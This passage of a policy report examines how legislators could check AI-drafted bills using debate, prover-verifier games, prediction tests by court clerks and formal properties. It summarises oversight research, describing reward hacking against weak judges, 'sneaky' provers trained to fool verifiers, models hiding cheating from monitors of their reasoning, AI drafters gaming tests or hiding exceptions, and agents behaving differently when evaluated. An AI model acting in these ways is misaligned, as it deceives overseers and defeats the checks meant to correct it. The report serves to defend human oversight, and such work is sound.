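The improvement for individual people is statistically significant but smaller than it looks. Guessing would give 50%, so a debate that only confused people would have raised the debate group's score from 41% to about 50%. The group with a single adviser started at 51%, so confusion could not have raised its score. Afterwards the two groups differed by nine points, but chance could explain that gap because the percentages fit groups of only about 90 and 80 people.

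The group result is more encouraging. Carro and colleagues calculated it by combining the judges' individual answers, giving more weight to confident ones. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards. A committee that used debate might do best to collect its members' answers privately before they discussed them.

A debate about a bill would need a claim with a right answer, such as "no driver will pay more under this bill than now". One AI system would defend the claim and the other would look for a driver who would pay more. Each would have to quote the clauses it relied on, and ordinary software could confirm that the quotations matched the bill. The legislator would then have to read only the disputed clauses.

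According to Carro and colleagues' review of earlier experiments, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Without that advantage, it did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. A legislator with a day to read a 1,484-page bill would be in a position close to that of the judge who can't see the text.

Debate is harder to test on questions of judgement. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective questions, so the researchers could not calculate the judges' accuracy. Whether 45 kilometres an hour past a school is "reasonable" is also partly subjective. Two AI systems could give a legislator good arguments on each side, but there would be no answer key to show whether the debate had improved her decision.

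Kenton and colleagues studied training a model through debate, with a weaker model as the judge. When the model was rewarded only for the judge's approval, it learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. Its reward kept rising while its answers got worse. Adding a critic largely prevented this. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The gain at the peak is small, but with debate, accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. This matters for legislation because developers would usually have no set of correct answers to use in deciding when to stop training.

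Debate may not keep working as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study by Engels and colleagues that compared oversight methods across four games. Debate had the highest success rate, but every method did worse as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Training a model to convince a weaker checker

Critique and debate help the checker after a model has produced its work, whereas a prover-verifier game trains the model to produce work that a weaker checker can check. Kirchner and colleagues used this method on school mathematics problems. They had found that when a model was trained only to get the right answer, its solutions became longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. A model trained only to produce the right legal outcomes might likewise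 draft statutes that people can't follow.

The game has a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier. The prover plays two roles. As the "helpful" prover, it earns a reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. As the "sneaky" prover, it earns a reward for solutions that are wrong but convince the verifier anyway. Each round first trains the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, then trains the prover against that verifier. If π(x) is the helpful prover's solution to problem x, and v is the verifier's score from 0 to 1, the ideal result has two properties:

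- **Completeness:** for every x, π(x) is correct and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- **Soundness:** for every x and every sneaky prover π′ of the same type, if π′(x) is wrong, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

Ideally, the verifier accepts all honest work and is never fooled. Real models only approximate this. Kirchner and colleagues found that over successive rounds the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool.

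They then tested whether solutions written for a small model were also easier for people to check. They gave 75 people up to 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, and collected 15,983 judgements. People became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions in later rounds. A small pilot also suggested that people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, but Kirchner and colleagues describe it as potentially flawed.

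Training for legibility made the model less accurate, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". According to Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, the legible model in the original study got about 60% of the problems right, compared with 80% for a model trained only for correctness. In Kim and Lee's method, one model solves the problem, and a "translator" then rewrites the solution, without changing the answer, so that a weaker model can check it. The solver got 57.0% of the problems right on its own and 56.9% after translation, while a version of the original method got only 22.3%. Translation therefore avoided the loss of accuracy, but Kim and Lee used small, old models and didn't test the translations on people.

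For a bill, one model could work out a detailed policy, and a translator could redraft it until a weaker model can predict the outcome of each case. A model in the sneaky role would try to slip an exception into the text without the weaker model noticing.

Both studies used problems with known answers, but a new speeding law has no answer key until someone decides what each driver should owe. The bill's sponsor could create one by deciding a few hundred example cases before anyone drafts the text. This would be slow, but it would force her to make choices that a chatbot might otherwise make for her. It would not work for parts of the law that she and her colleagues deliberately leave to the courts.

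### A prediction test for a draft law

A legislature could test whether people understand a draft by asking them to predict what it will do. The following procedure is this report's own illustration, not an established method:

1. Officials decide who must be able to understand the bill, and recruit 30 of those people. For a bill on speeding fines, they might choose court clerks.
2. Simple software draws 300 cases at random from last year's speeding notices and lists the facts of each.
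3. Each clerk reads the draft and works out what the driver would owe in ten of the cases, without help from AI.
4. The AI system that will apply the law decides the same 300 cases, without seeing the clerks' answers.
5. A lawyer examines every mismatch to find out whether the clerk misread the text, the system misapplied it or the text was unclear.

The test would easily catch a common exception that readers overlooked. In the earlier example, exceptions to the half-price discount covered 180 drivers in every 1,000. If the clerks missed those exceptions and the AI system applied them, about 54 of the 300 answers would differ.

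A clean result would also be informative. If the true mismatch rate were p, the chance of finding no mismatch in 300 independent cases would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the true mismatch rate were 1%, the chance of finding no mismatches in 300 cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A higher rate would make that result even less likely, so officials who found no mismatches could put the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of cases gives approximately the same limit. A single mismatch would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

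That limit applies only to readers and cases like those in the test. A test of thirty court clerks on last year's notices is poor evidence of how drivers would read the law, or of how anyone would apply it to a new kind of vehicle. The clerks and the AI system could also agree because both missed the same exception, or agree on a result that no legislator wanted. Legislators would still have to check whether some of the results were good.

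Testing one provision on 300 cases takes only 25 hours of reading, at five minutes a case. A bill with 200 such provisions would take 5,000 hours, so officials would have to choose which provisions to test.

### Exceptions that a random test would miss

The main weakness of random testing is that it can miss rare exceptions. If an exception changes the result in one case in 10,000, there is a 97% chance that none of the 300 test cases involves it. If the police issue two million notices a year, the exception still affects 200 drivers. Officials would need to test about 30,000 random cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one that involves the exception.

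Someone hiding an exception could make it even narrower. A lobbyist might get a clause into the bill cancelling fines for "vehicles operated under a permit listed in Schedule 3 on 1 January", when only one haulage company has such a permit. If the case files don't record permits, no number of random cases will expose the clause. An AI drafter with its own aims could do the same, and it might know how officials draw the test cases.

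Officials would therefore need to search for odd cases as well as sample ordinary ones. An AI critic could earn credit for each case it finds where the draft gives a result that readers did not expect. A person can then check that case quickly. If someone has turned parts of a law into code, a solver program can search all possible combinations of facts for those parts.

Officials could also test the search by planting exceptions. Suppose they hide ten in a copy of the bill, and reviewers working with a critic find seven. If real hidden exceptions are about as hard to find, the reviewers would miss roughly three in ten. Here the officials take the sneaky role from the prover-verifier game, which gives them known answers to check against even when the law itself has none. The estimate would be too optimistic if a lobbyist or a powerful model could hide exceptions better than the officials.

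### Why proof checkers are a poor model for statutes

A proof checker, such as Lean, is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. If a mathematician trusts the checker and understands the theorem, she can rely on a verified proof from an AI system even if it has 100,000 steps and no human could follow it. A legislature might seem able to pass an unreadable statute in the same way, once a program had verified it.

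A statute is more like a theorem, which a mathematician has to understand, than like a proof, which she can leave to a program to check. The theorem is usually short, and it specifies exactly what the proof has to establish. A program has no such specification to check a statute against. The sponsor's aim, such as "fair fines for speeding", is too vague, and the members who voted for the bill may have wanted different things. If someone wrote down exactly what every driver should owe in every situation, that document would be the statute, and people would have to be able to read it.

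A program also cannot prove that a decision follows a statute if the statute doesn't settle the question. Kolt and colleagues list formal guarantees as one option for ensuring that AI systems comply with law, alongside weaker probabilistic assurances, but they point out that law will inevitably be an incomplete guide in some situations.

A legislature could still specify some properties that a law must have. For the speeding discount, one might be that paying sooner never costs more. The discount lacks this property if the twelve months are read as running back from the date of payment. Suppose a driver with a $200 penalty received a notice on 14 March 2026 and an earlier one on 17 March 2025. If she pays on 16 March, the earlier notice falls within the twelve months and she owes $200. If she waits until 20 March, it no longer counts and she owes $100.

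A program could find this flaw in a coded version of the law, and legislators could read ten such properties much faster than the bill. The properties would protect only against problems someone thought to rule out, so broad ones would help most. For example, a rule that no fine may depend on who owns the vehicle would block the haulage company's exception and many others like it.

### Gaming the measure

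If a bill had to pass a legibility test, drafters would write for the test. They might move the difficult rules into a schedule or a later regulation. The bill would then be easier to read, but drivers would still have to work out the same rules. AI drafters could game the test in less obvious ways. When a small Google training run put pressure on a model's written reasoning, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent, but the share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to a company report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

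Officials could make gaming harder by testing the bill together with every schedule it relies on, and by drawing new cases after the drafters have submitted the final text. Developers should also avoid training a drafting model on its test scores. Even without such training, an AI drafter could pass the test by resubmitting. If it submitted twenty versions of a bill, each with a true mismatch rate of 1%, there would be a 63% chance that at least one got through 300 cases without a mismatch. Limiting resubmissions would therefore be as important as the number of cases.

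### Whether human overseers can do the job

The prediction test and similar tests rely on people to check carefully. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in a 2022 article that people are often unable to provide the oversight that policies expect of them. He also warned that such policies can make faulty systems seem acceptable, because people assume somebody is watching.

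*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment that fits this concern. In it, 36 people supervised an AI agent on programming tasks. The agent's work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes had hidden defects. People often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. They ran generic checks that could not reveal the problem, or saw evidence of it and misread it. A bill that gives a $220 deduction where the sponsor wanted a $1,000 benefit has the same kind of defect, because nothing in the text looks wrong.

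People may also misunderstand what oversight involves. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants oversaw an AI system that graded students' tests. Most first tried to regrade every test themselves, then realised they could not finish. They later proposed concentrating on important cases, such as tests with full marks or none. A legislator who tries to reread an entire AI-drafted bill will probably run into the same problem.

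Reminding people that the AI can be wrong may not be enough. *Confirmation bias* (2025) examined how to help people judge answers from a system they knew was usually but not always right. The researchers concluded that meaningful help was difficult to provide.

These findings are a strong objection to rules that merely require a person to approve AI work, but a weaker one to the prediction test, because a clerk has to commit to an answer before she sees what the AI decided. She can't pass by approving a text that seems plausible, and if she doesn't understand it, the mismatches between her answers and the AI's will reveal this. Green proposed that agencies be required to produce evidence that a form of human oversight works before relying on it. Planted exceptions would be one way to get that evidence. But officials would have to act on bad results, and a government in a hurry might prefer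 not to run the test.

### The loss of useful detail

A strict legibility requirement could also make law worse. The easiest way to pass a reading test is to delete exceptions, including the one for a driver rushing a dying passenger to hospital. Drafters could also replace a precise rule with a vague one, although the prediction test would penalise this if readers and the AI system interpreted the vague rule differently. The study that linked more detailed laws in US states to faster growth suggests that some legal detail is valuable.

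Kim and Lee's translator suggests that a drafter can sometimes make a text easier to check without changing its content, as good plain-language drafters already try to do. But mathematics may be an easy case, because a shorter route to the same answer loses nothing. In law, a tax exception that protects a small group of people takes up space however well it is worded.

A requirement could allow for this by setting different standards for different readers. Drivers might have to be able to predict their own fines, while only specialists would have to be able to predict how the law applied to haulage companies with vehicles in several countries. The legislature could also make an exception for a provision that failed the test, as long as the legislature gave a public reason, much as French courts accept complexity that serves a sufficient public interest. Members would then have to defend the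 detail openly, but the requirement would be worthless if the majority always granted itself an exception.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the more value limits on AI influence sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to get around them, and that such limits are less effective if only some countries adopt them. A legibility requirement that delayed every bill by a year would face the same pressure. Testing a few important provisions for a few days each would be easier to sustain.

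### Kolt's circularity problem

The deepest objection to steering AI systems by law is that AI systems may come to write much of the law. The plan resembles an older idea from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, that law could control computer code. But AI systems now write some of the code, and if they also wrote much of the law, the plan would be "dizzyingly circular", as Kolt puts it. For example, an AI agent with influence over cryptocurrency regulation could loosen the rules or their enforcement to allow its own transactions.

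Some scholars respond that AI agents should become formal participants in the legal system, with rights and duties of their own. Kolt warns that this could backfire, because legal recognition helped corporations become powerful enough to shape the law for their own ends and might do the same for AI agents.

Tests of legibility can become circular too, if one model drafts the bill, invents the test cases, criticises the draft and decides whether the readers were right. Any blind spot in that model would affect every stage, so a clause like the one on leased cars, whose effect no driver would guess, might pass every check.

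People can break the circle by doing some of the steps without AI. In the prediction test, the clerks give their answers unaided, simple software draws the cases from real records, and a human lawyer reviews the mismatches. Legislators could also write the rules of the test themselves, since those would fit on a few pages. People would not have to write every law. Companies have long helped to write rules that bind them, and outsiders can object to those rules because they can read them. Kolt points out that human law has a mixed record of controlling companies, so the comparison is a reason to think the problem is manageable, not solved.

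A system could apply the speeding law exactly as the clerks expected in 300 test cases but still apply it differently to real drivers. Kolt notes that AI agents often detect when someone is evaluating them and may behave differently as a result. Officials could look for this by repeating the test after the law took effect, using fines the system had already decided. The clerks would see the facts of each case but not the fine, and the system would have had no sign that anyone would check those decisions.
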